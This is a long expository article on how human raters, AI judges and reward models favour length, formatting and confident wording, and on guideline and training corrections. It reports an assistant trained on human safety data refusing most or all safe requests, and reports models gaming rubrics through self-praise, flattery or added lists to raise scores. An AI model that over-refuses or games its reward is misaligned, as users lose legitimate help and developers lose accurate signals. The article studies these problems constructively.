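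Warning raters about style may not be enough either. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to decide whether a person or the language model GPT-3 had written a text. An untrained group was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and mentioned form nearly twice as often as content. One of the trained groups read that repetition and factual mistakes were useful clues, while grammar, spelling and style could mislead, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy.

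Worked examples with feedback raised overall accuracy to 55%, with the largest gain for stories, and made people pay more attention to content. Each kind of training had 390 participants, so the weak results are not simply due to a small sample. But accuracy is an indirect measure of whether people followed the warning, because they could have stopped relying on grammar and still been unable to recognize GPT-3's writing.

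### Evidence from essay marking

Essay examiners have used written rubrics and rater training for decades, yet longer essays still tend to get higher marks. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) describe a review in which most correlations between length and marks were between 0.5 and 0.7. In another study, word count explained 39% of the variance in essay marks on the SAT, an American college admissions test. The link appears even when the rubric doesn't mention length.

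Their own data included 2,389 English essays by pupils in Germany and Switzerland, marked by highly trained raters. The pupils' English proficiency and background explained 38% of the variance in marks, and adding word count raised this to 62%. Some of that increase may be justified, since an argument takes space to develop and writing a lot in 30 minutes is a sign of fluency.

The researchers then gave the same rubric to 84 trainee teachers who had no experience of rating such essays. They chose 45 essays so that length was unrelated to the trained raters' marks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the trainees gave short essays an average of 3.11 and long ones 2.70, with the largest difference among weak essays. The two groups of raters therefore showed opposite tendencies with the same rubric. It's hard to know which group was biased. If the trained raters had been too generous to long essays, a short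 essay would have been better than a long one with the same mark, and the trainees would have been right to prefer it.

Experience doesn't clearly weaken the link between length and marks. Two older studies found that experienced raters' marks correlated slightly more strongly with length than novices' marks did. One proposal is to train raters on sample essays that vary in length at every mark, but Fleckenstein and colleagues regard the effect of training as an open question. Randomized evidence is scarce. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, Raczynski (2014) assigned 66 essay raters to two kinds of training and noted how little such research existed for large-scale writing tests.

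In one experiment, trainee teachers had explicit instructions to grade on content alone, but errors in punctuation, grammar and spelling still affected their marks. This is the closest parallel to a rule such as "ignore the formatting". Separate scales help only if the criterion has little to do with length. In a study of primary school essays, length correlated at 0.62 with both overall quality and content scores, but at only 0.09 with scores for correct grammar and spelling.

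Some of this probably applies to assistant answers. Length can affect the marks even when the rubric leaves it out, and training raters to agree with one another can spread a preference for length if the people who set the standard have one. Companies that drop raters for disagreeing with the majority run the same risk.

The size of the correlations shouldn't carry over to ratings of assistant responses, though. Length is some evidence of a pupil's ability because every extra sentence takes work, but a language model can add 300 words with almost no effort. Examiners also measure the writer's skill, whereas assistant raters judge how useful a text is to its reader. And examiners mark one essay at a time against a fixed scale instead of choosing between two texts.

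### Three ways an instruction can fail

If a guideline tells raters to reject padding but padded answers keep winning, the raters may not be noticing the padding, in which case worked examples could help. Or they may follow the rule only when someone is checking their work, which regular audits could help with. They may also notice the padding but still value it, perhaps because they find useful what the guideline's author considers filler. If they sincerely value the extra text, the developer should consider whether the rule is wrong.

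Most of the experiments above can't separate these explanations. The reviewers in the study by Goldberg and colleagues may have missed the repetition or taken it for thoroughness. The crowdworkers who passed over errors in assertive answers probably didn't notice them, but they may have skipped fact-checking because they didn't expect anyone to repeat it.

A better design would give raters pairs of responses that differ only in padding, along with a rule against padding. It would randomly vary whether the padding is highlighted and whether raters expect a supervisor to review the batch. After choosing a response, raters would mark any passages they thought unnecessary.

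| Reason the rule fails | Can raters point out the padding? | Effect of highlighting it | Effect of announcing a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't notice it | Rarely | Padded answers win less often | Small, unless raters start reading more carefully |
| They notice it but value it | They can find the passages but may not call them unnecessary | Small | Small if they sincerely think the text is useful |
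| They comply only while checked | Usually | Small | Padded answers win less often |

Highlighting may itself suggest which answer to reject, so another group should see useful passages highlighted instead. The test pairs also have to look like ordinary work, so that they measure what raters do when they don't expect a review. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers passed a hidden attention check more than 97% of the time by giving a lower score to an answer to the wrong prompt. That is a good test of whether people are reading at all, but not of whether they apply a rule about style.

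Another common check is to ask the same question twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating comparisons, rewording them and changing the order of answers to separate stable preferences from careless or accidental choices. But they point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency check. A rater who always values padding will pass too. Asking raters which answer follows the guideline, and separately which one they would rather receive, would show where the two differ.

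Excluding raters who fail consistency checks can also change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A confusing guideline might itself make raters inconsistent, so an experiment on guideline wording should set its exclusion rules in advance and report results with and without the excluded raters.

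The experiment could be fairly small by the standards of preference data. If padded answers won 60% of comparisons without the rule and 55% with it, about 1,500 independent comparisons per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In practice, the experiment would need more comparisons because each rater judges many pairs, and more still if it also tested highlighting and reviews. But a developer that collects as many rankings as OpenAI did for InstructGPT could run it on a small part of its normal rating work.

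## Experiments with AI raters that follow written instructions

AI raters let researchers cheaply test different wordings of instructions on the same answers. In 2023, Saito and colleagues paid about $0.05 for each GPT-4 judgement, a fifteenth of their estimate for a human one. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports a cost of about $0.001 per judgement for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even when the model judges each pair twice. At that price, an experiment with 1,500 comparisons in each of two groups would cost about $3.

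### An instruction to ignore length

An early instruction of this kind comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups for testing chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave AI raters a prompt containing the sentence "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." The same prompt lists "depth" and "level of detail" among the qualities to consider, so a rater has to reward detail without rewarding the extra words it takes.

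To test whether padding alone could make an AI rater prefer an answer, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword the items and put the reworded list before the original, so a list of five items, for example, became ten with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two.

One question was about the central dogma of molecular biology, the principle that genetic information passes from DNA to RNA to protein. GPT-3.5 chose the answer that explained both steps twice, calling it "more detailed and accurate". The choice was wrong, but detail was one of the qualities on its list.

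Zheng and colleagues don't report a run without the sentence on length, so their results can't show what effect it had. GPT-4 may have avoided favouring the padded answers simply because it recognised repetition better. The other two models apparently received the same instruction and still favoured the padded answers.

GPT-4 still tended to favour length in ordinary answers. Saito and colleagues had it compare answers to three creative writing prompts, and it almost always chose the longer one when the difference in length was large. They then compared GPT-4's choices with the human choices in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had preferred the longer answer, but much less often with those who had preferred the shorter one. On a measure of this gap, where zero means no difference, GPT-4 scored 0.33 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.43.

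Their prompt opens with the same words as MT-Bench's, but the published version omits the middle, where the sentence on length would be. If they kept that sentence, it clearly didn't stop length from influencing the ratings.

### When better instructions increase length bias

Soumik tested five models from 2024 and 2025 with several judging prompts. A minimal prompt asked only for a verdict and a reason, while a second required step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A third also required scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. With the third prompt, the model judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

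In one set of 50 pairs, a model had expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. Some expansions were shorter than the originals, so Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A score of +0.40 could mean 70% for the longer answer and 30% for the shorter, or 50% and 10% with the rest ties.

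| AI rater | Minimal prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Four of the five models leaned further towards the longer answer under both of the more elaborate prompts. Small changes mean little with 50 pairs, since a score would move by 0.08 if two verdicts switched. GPT-4o's score changed by much more. Soumik suggests that these prompts may lead raters to see the longer answer as more thorough. The combined prompt may add to this, because its criteria include completeness and depth but not concision.

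When Soumik cut good answers to about 40% of their length, every model chose the complete version at least 88% of the time under all three prompts, so word count alone did not determine their choices.

A prompt that brings an AI rater closer to human judgments can also make it favor longer answers. On 400 comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels rose from 58% with the minimal prompt to 65% with step-by-step analysis and 69.5% with the combined prompt. Across the same prompts, its slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones. A developer who chose the prompt only for its agreement with human raters would have unknowingly made the rater more tolerant of padding.

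#### Markdown

Soumik also paired markdown answers with plain-prose versions of the same content. With the minimal prompt, four of the models strongly preferred markdown, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o scored 0.10. The step-by-step prompt lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, even though it strengthened Claude's preference for length. The combined prompt undid most of the reduction for Gemini and left Claude at 0.73, slightly above where it started.

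Some of the preference for markdown may be justified. It was near its maximum for three models on mathematics, where headings and lists can separate the steps, and much weaker for creative writing. Soumik compared the models with two people on 30 pairs. The people chose markdown 57% of the time, and four of the models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This is a rough benchmark, because one of the two people was Soumik and the two agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs.

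Soumik recommends either removing formatting differences before AI raters compare responses or telling the raters to disregard them, but did not test that instruction. Removing the formatting is more certain to work, although raters could then give no credit for useful tables.

### How strong the biases are to begin with

Models vary widely in how much bias an instruction has to overcome. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured this bias with JudgeBiasBench, which they built from human comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference. For each style feature, a model rewrote the better answer to weaken the feature and the worse answer to add it. A stronger model then removed pairs where the rewriting had changed which answer was better. The table shows the share of each rater's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

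| AI rater | Length | Formatting | Confident wording | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 22.3% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Auto-J 13B | 73.8% | 61.9% | 45.5% | 32.7% |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 51.4% |

The last two models were trained specifically to judge answers, yet they did much worse than the better general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this training can encourage models to rely on superficial cues. The specialist models are also small, which may explain part of the difference.

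The percentages probably overstate the bias of the best raters. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct, so some of these changes look like ordinary inconsistency. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

The formatting results are also open to dispute. The benchmark treats layout as irrelevant to quality, but the NVIDIA guidelines used for the original human choices allow raters to prefer readable formatting. The benchmark could therefore count an AI rater as biased for following those guidelines when two responses are close in quality.

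Zhou and colleagues reduced the biases through training that included pairs in which the worse answer had the more attractive style; they did not test different instructions. For one small AI rater, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong fell from 26.9% to 10.8% across all the biases. The same training without those pairs reduced it only to 20.7%.

### Giving each rater one thing to judge

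An AI rater may ignore a quality more easily if another rater is responsible for it. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) had models compare spoken answers, first with one rater judging everything and then with three specialists deciding by majority vote. One specialist judged the words and ignored the sound, another judged tone and expressiveness and ignored the content, and the third judged only the clarity and naturalness of the speech.

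The researchers used the verdicts to rank 13 speech systems and compared that ranking with one based on human choices. With specialists, the correlation rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instructions to ignore other qualities may have contributed little to this improvement, since combining three votes normally gives a steadier result than relying on one. The researchers did not test specialists without those instructions.

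### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI divided the task further by having a model answer narrow yes-or-no questions about each response. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that it did this partly because of problems with human raters. When raters ranked responses to requests about self-harm, some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

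According to Mu and colleagues, raters with underspecified instructions may have to rely on their personal biases, and an assistant trained on their ratings can become overcautious or judgmental. Fixing this often requires relabelling the data.

Their alternative works as follows:

1. Researchers write short propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, states that the assistant can't comply, or criticizes the user's request or values.
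2. They write rules that rank combinations of these propositions. For a request that the assistant should refuse outright, a brief apology and a plain refusal are ideal. A judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer that supplies the forbidden content ranks lowest.
3. A grader model judges each proposition by answering yes or no. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1.
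4. A formula multiplies these numbers by weights and adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness.

With r for the helpfulness score, φ for each number from the grader and w for its weight, the total reward is

R = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The sum also includes the estimated probabilities that the answer belongs to broader classes such as "ideal". To set the weights, OpenAI generated four answers of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts. For every pair of differently ranked answers, the fitting procedure minimizes

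max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

This penalty is zero when the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a judgmental refusal 1.8 points and a polite one 1.5. The grader estimates a 0.9 probability that the first is judgmental and a 0.1 probability that the second is. If the "judgmental" proposition has a weight of −2, the totals become 0 and 1.3, so the polite refusal leads by 1.3 points and the penalty is zero.

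Mu and colleagues found that models were more accurate on such narrow questions than when applying a whole policy at once. On answers the researchers had labelled themselves, average accuracy also rose with the grader's size, from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest.

#### Comparison with human safety data

The researchers then trained assistants in three ways and judged their answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

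| Training data | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The human comparisons produced the safest assistant, but it refused far more requests it should have answered. Vague instructions can't fully explain this, because the raters had detailed scoring guidelines and several months of experience with similar work.

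An earlier failure suggests another explanation. The first assistant trained on the human data refused every safe request in the test, even though the policy required it to answer. OpenAI had told raters to collect varied answers, but the data for safe requests contained too few low-ranked refusals for the reward model to learn that refusing was bad.

Rule-based rewards avoid this loss because the grader applies the propositions directly to each answer during training. They also require much less human labelling (518 answers, used to refine the grader's prompts). But they work best when developers can specify what they want. Checking whether an answer is as long as the user needs is harder than checking whether it contains a short apology.

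### How models learn to satisfy style rules

An assistant trained with written rules learns whatever the grader rewards, even when the grader is mistaken. When Mu and colleagues used small graders, the trained assistant refused in good style but also refused too many safe requests. They think the small graders mainly encouraged refusal itself. With medium-sized graders, the assistant refused fewer safe requests, but its style got worse. Only the largest grader gave good results on both. A developer who checked only the style of refusals could have concluded that the smallest grader worked well.

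The automated tests of style used the same propositions as the training, but with different prompts and without the fitted weights. If the grader mistook a coldly worded sentence for an apology, that sentence could count as a success in both the reward and the test. Mu and colleagues acknowledged the risk of shared errors and added other safety evaluations, but the main human evaluation covered refusals and disallowed content, not style.

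The mix of training prompts can also affect how well an assistant learns a style rule. OpenAI wanted its assistant to respond to some requests about self-harm with an empathetic apology followed by a refusal. The assistant did this poorly when such requests were about a quarter as common as safe ones in the training prompts. Its style improved when OpenAI made the two equally common without changing the rule.

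Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open model Kimi K2, used written style rules for a wider range of conversations. Its technical report, *Kimi K2: Open Agentic Intelligence* (2025), describes how the model compares its own answers using a rubric and is then trained on the results. The rubric combines general criteria, such as clarity and relevance, with bans intended to prevent the model from gaming it. An answer must not begin by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good.

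A model can easily impress a rater by opening with "Great question", which fits almost any prompt, or by closing with a sentence about how thoroughly it covered the topic. Banning both habits is sensible, but a ban covers only the tricks developers have already noticed.

Moonshot concedes that its rubric may favour answers that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous. The rubric rewards direct answers and discourages self-qualification, including disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". It could penalize useful warnings, as could a guideline that consists only of "avoid hedging".

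### What transfers to people

An AI rater receives the full instructions with every pair of answers, while a person may read them once and later judge from memory. If an AI rater keeps choosing padded answers despite a rule against padding, it probably hasn't forgotten the rule. It may not recognise the padding, or another instruction may favour the padded answer. A person could fail for either of those reasons, or because they are tired or rushed, so an instruction that works on AI raters may still fail with people.

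AI raters also have biases from their own training that don't reliably match human biases. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and AI raters on multilingual answers, found that people favoured longer answers slightly more than the AI raters did. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, the AI raters chose the longer one about 60% of the time. The effect of wording on an AI rater is therefore a poor estimate of its effect on people, who may have more or less bias to correct.

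Information about the user is more likely to transfer between AI and human raters. In the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, it made both less likely to cite surface features such as length and tone.

AI raters could also help developers find contradictions in a draft guideline. A developer could give them two versions of a prompt, one that includes "level of detail" and one that leaves it out. A large difference in how often the raters prefer padded responses would show that the phrase conflicts with the rule on length. The developer could then test both versions with a smaller number of human raters.

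People may also find it easier to set style aside when they are told exactly which feature to ignore. Zhou and colleagues had two doctoral students check 100 of the rewritten pairs in JudgeBiasBench. The instructions named the added feature and said it was "never a reason to prefer a response". The students agreed with each other in 97% of cases on whether the better answer was still better. But they could also see which answer people had originally preferred, a hint that ordinary raters don't get.

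## What reward models learn about style, and corrections made in training

A guideline affects users only if it changes what the reward model scores highly, or what the assistant learns when direct optimization replaces the reward model. The calculation below uses invented inputs to illustrate how a modest change in raters' choices could become a large change in an assistant's answers. The evidence comes after it.

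### An illustration: from raters' choices to longer answers

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers and pick the longer one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer answer's reward exceeds the shorter one's by the log-odds of its winning, which is ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. If we also assume for simplicity that the two answers in each pair differ in length by one standard deviation, the reward rises by 0.49 points per standard deviation of length.

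The developer now adds a rule to ignore length, and half the raters obey it. Those raters pick the longer answer 50% of the time, while the others stay at 62%. The rate across all raters falls to 56%, and the log-odds fall to 0.24.

The developer then trains the assistant, with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. If this training reached its theoretical optimum, it would multiply each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescale the results to add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.1, a value that Zhang and colleagues used in some of their experiments. Let z be an answer's length, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and let the reward be b × z. If lengths follow a normal distribution, then

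exp(−z²/2) × exp(bz/β) = constant × exp(−(z − b/β)²/2)

The right-hand side is the same bell curve, shifted by b/β standard deviations, so mean length rises by 4.9 standard deviations without the rule and by 2.4 with it. If answers started at an average of 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the average would rise to about 445 words without the rule and 320 with it.

A tie-break rule favouring the shorter answer can remove the drift towards length even if it applies to few pairs. Suppose raters see 20% of these pairs as tied and always pick the shorter answer in them, but still choose the longer one in 62% of the rest. The longer answer then wins 0.8 × 62% of all the pairs, or just under 50%. The rule has this effect because it cuts the longer answer's share of wins in tied pairs from 62% to zero, while a rater who ignores length cuts it only to 50%.

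| Scenario | Longer answer wins | Log-odds | Shift in mean length, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 62% | 0.49 | +4.9 |
| Half the raters ignore length | 56% | 0.24 | +2.4 |
| All raters pick the shorter answer in tied pairs | 49.6% | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| Half the raters pick the shorter answer in tied pairs | 55.8% | 0.23 | +2.3 |
| Raters follow the tie-break, but the developer discards tied pairs | 62% | 0.49 | +4.9 |

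The last row matters in practice, because developers often drop close calls from the training data.

The sizes of these shifts are unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.01 at the start of training with another algorithm, which would imply a shift of 49 standard deviations. In practice, training stops long before that, and a starting model rarely produces answers so far from its average. The comparison between rows is more useful, but it assumes that a reward model learns a preference exactly as strong as the raters', which is often not the case.

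### Small imbalances and strong preferences

In an early study, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets. Their results show how a reward model can turn a slight imbalance in its training data into a strong preference. The 7-billion-parameter models they used are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
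|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Votes on technical forums | Generated automatically |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same after balancing the data by length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy before balancing | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

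WebGPT had the mildest imbalance but produced the reward model most closely tied to length. The researchers tracked the models' confidence on each training pair and found that the models barely distinguished the two answers in most pairs. The models' confident predictions mostly followed length, and so did most of their confident mistakes. If correctness is hard for a model to recognize, a few easy pairs in which the longer answer won may influence it more than thousands of difficult ones.

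This weakens the first part of the illustration, because a guideline that halved raters' preference for length might not halve the reward model's. Even balancing the data may not be enough. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed. On WebGPT it disappeared, but the model also lost most of its ability to predict which answer people preferred.

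Balancing worked best on Stack. An assistant trained with the balanced reward model gave shorter answers than it had before training, and AI raters preferred these answers to the standard version's 57% of the time. Technical questions may offer a reward model other features that are easy to learn.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting assistant beat its starting point in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for one trained with the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were AI raters, which might have favored longer answers. However, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only about half the time on these two datasets, even though it was longer than the trained assistant's answers. The researchers suspect that the penalty for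 drifting from the starting model kept the assistant from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

#### A hundred pairs

Reward models can learn formatting preferences from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with lists or bold text from a dataset of AI judgements, then added a small number of pairs in which the answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one won. They tested each reward model on 200 similar pairs.

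Without any added pairs, the reward model chose lists 51% of the time. Adding about 100 list pairs, or 0.14% of the dataset, raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 raised it to 77.5%. Bold text needed more examples, as 100 pairs raised the preference for it only from 57.5% to 61%, but 500 raised it to 88%.

The answers in ordinary comparisons differ in many ways, so a hundred such comparisons would probably teach a reward model much less about lists. The experiment also ran in only one direction. Still, it suggests near-ties have more influence than their number implies, because their answers may differ in little except style. If so, a tie-break rule could have a larger effect than the illustration suggests, provided the developer keeps the ties.

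The assistant, Llama 3 8B, already used bold text and lists heavily, and it used more of both after training with any of the reward models, including the one that had seen no formatted answers. The increase was larger when the assistant kept producing new answers for the reward model to score during training. Generating new answers gives the assistant more chances to hit on what scores well, and adding a list is an easier way to raise the score than improving an argument.

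### Where reward models and people disagree

Scoring lists highly isn't a fault in a reward model if people like the same lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore gave the same counterfactual pairs to reward models and to people. They tested length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones), with 100 questions for each feature. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public collection of comparisons.

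Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. For every feature except vagueness, the judges were crowdworkers from the US and the UK. They could choose either answer or call a tie, and had to justify their choice. They were told to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" but were given no rule on how much either should count. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology and required expertise, so three of the researchers judged those answers. They knew what the study was testing, which makes their verdicts less independent.

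On average across the features, people were slightly less likely to choose the version that exaggerated a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was clearly more likely to choose it (+0.36).

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. On both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half the pairs. By this test, their strong preference for structure is the least worrying of the five. They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and disagreed with the human majority in only 12.6% of pairs.

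On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often overall than people did, but they disagreed with the majority on about 41% of individual pairs. AI raters chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced human comparisons with AI judgements could therefore end up with a more flattering assistant without changing the guideline.

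#### How firm the human verdicts are

The human verdicts on length are an unreliable standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous verdict as full agreement and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds. On that scale, agreement about length averaged 71.9%, so all three people agreed in only about 16% of the pairs with a clear winner. The same calculation gives about 42% for structure and about 57% for vagueness.

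Because so many votes were split, three other people would often have reached a different verdict. Even a reward model that perfectly matched the average person would have disagreed with some of these majorities. The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is better evidence, because random disagreements partly cancel out in an average.

#### Tracing the preference to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. Besides the 65.5% win rate for structured answers, they found that answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. They conclude that reward models turn small imbalances in the data into exaggerated preferences.

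That fits the results for structure less well than it first appears. In the counterfactual pairs, both the reward models and people showed a far stronger preference for structure than the training data did, because a feature stands out more when it is isolated.

For jargon, the reward models' 47.5% is closer to the training data than to the test participants' verdicts. The raters behind the training data may have tolerated technical language more than the test participants did. Or jargon in ordinary answers may be a sign of expertise, while the rewriting adds jargon that only gets in the way, as when "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis" in the researchers' example. A reward model can learn a reasonable association from ordinary answers and then apply it to text where it doesn't hold.

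None of this identifies a guideline as the cause. The training collection combines several datasets, including HelpSteer2, and their raters worked from different instructions.

### Confident wording and overcorrected length

Confident wording is a harder test for reward models than length because its value depends on whether the answer is right. *One Bias After Another* uses an ideal order much like OpenAI's, with direct correct answers at the top and direct wrong ones at the bottom. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and checked whether five reward models followed that order.

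All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, their accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. Training with reward models like these would teach an assistant to sound sure of itself even when it is guessing.

Raters who follow OpenAI's order and raters who simply dislike hedges can both teach this habit to a reward model that can't always identify right answers. A better guideline could help only with the dislike of hedges.

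The researchers also labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward models favoured high confidence more when they had identified the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and near zero for the worst, so a model could often reward confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

The same study found that several newer reward models were biased against long answers. The researchers compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with two kinds of correct answer, one averaging 171 words and the other 477. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was long. The newer ones chose it less often, so padding a correct answer could make them prefer a wrong one. The newer models' developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length.

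A school mathematics problem doesn't need a 477-word answer, so some penalty for padding is reasonable, but it shouldn't be so large that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one. Reward models don't all need correcting in the same direction, and a guideline against long answers would probably make one of these newer models worse.

### Corrections that leave the guidelines alone

Most attempts to fix these biases change the reward model and leave raters' choices as they are. An engineer can apply such a correction without hiring anyone and measure the result within days. The engineer also has to decide which preferences count as bias, which would otherwise be up to the guideline's author or the rater.

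#### Scoring verbosity separately

The HelpSteer2 reward model's separate scores let Wang and colleagues leave verbosity out when they trained assistants. They used

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

A long answer therefore gains nothing from its verbosity score and loses nothing either.

Answers stayed about the same length during training, averaging 1,514 characters at the start and between 1,444 and 1,532 at the end, depending on the method. That is encouraging, since this kind of training often makes answers longer, but the researchers didn't train a comparable assistant on a single overall score. Leaving out verbosity also doesn't remove a preference for length that raters have expressed in their helpfulness scores. That preference was weak in HelpSteer2, which may explain the stable length just as well.

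The main drawback of separate scales is the rater time they require, and their benefit depends heavily on the quality of the scores. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model separately on the original HelpSteer dataset and its successor, HelpSteer2. It scored 66.1% on a general test of reward models after training on the first and 88.8% after training on the second. Too much else changed between the two projects to tell how much the guidelines contributed, but separate scales clearly weren't enough by themselves to produce the higher score.

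#### Splitting length from quality

Most datasets have no verbosity scores. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, showed how to separate length from quality using ordinary comparisons. Their reward model produces two numbers for each answer, a quality score and a length score. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer the rater preferred. An extra term in the training objective pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation with length towards one:

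extra term = |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

The length score thus captures the part of the raters' choices that length can explain. Once the reward model is ready, the developer discards that score and trains the assistant on the quality score alone.

With the correction, the rank correlation between reward and answer length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students who compared answers of similar length preferred those from assistants trained with the corrected reward.

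The average combines a loss and a gain. The corrected model matched the raters' choice less often when they had preferred the longer answer (82.4%, down from 86.8%) and more often when they had preferred the shorter one (45.4%, up from 39.3%). It still chose the longer answer in most pairs where raters had preferred the shorter one. The quality score may still depend on features that usually accompany length, such as the number of points an answer covers. In some of these pairs, the longer answer may also have been better and the rater mistaken.

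The method also shares two weaknesses with LMSYS's style control. It averages over different kinds of question, and it can remove a justified preference for longer answers.

The data for this experiment came from Open Assistant, where LAION told people not to rank replies by length. Despite this rule, the preferred reply was the longer one in 66% of pairs in the test portion, and the uncorrected reward model learned to favour length. The rule may still have had an effect, because nobody knows what the share would have been without it. LAION's other rules also allowed raters to prefer longer replies for reasons other than length.

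#### Deleting formatted answers

The simplest correction for lists and bold text is to delete every pair that contains them. Zhang and colleagues tried this, which removed 57% of their data. The resulting reward model had almost no preference for formatting, but its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

They then adapted the two-score method by counting bold passages and list items instead of words. This reduced how often the model chose bold text from 89% to 50.5% and lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on difficult chats rose slightly to 72.8%. Bold text was so rare that many batches contained none, which made the correlation meaningless. They therefore had to group formatted answers and skip the correction for batches without any. Without this step, correcting for bold text lowered accuracy considerably.

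#### Adding pairs in which the exaggerated style loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models with extra training examples. They looked for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. Each new example pairs the original winner with this altered loser. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature were enough to retrain the models.

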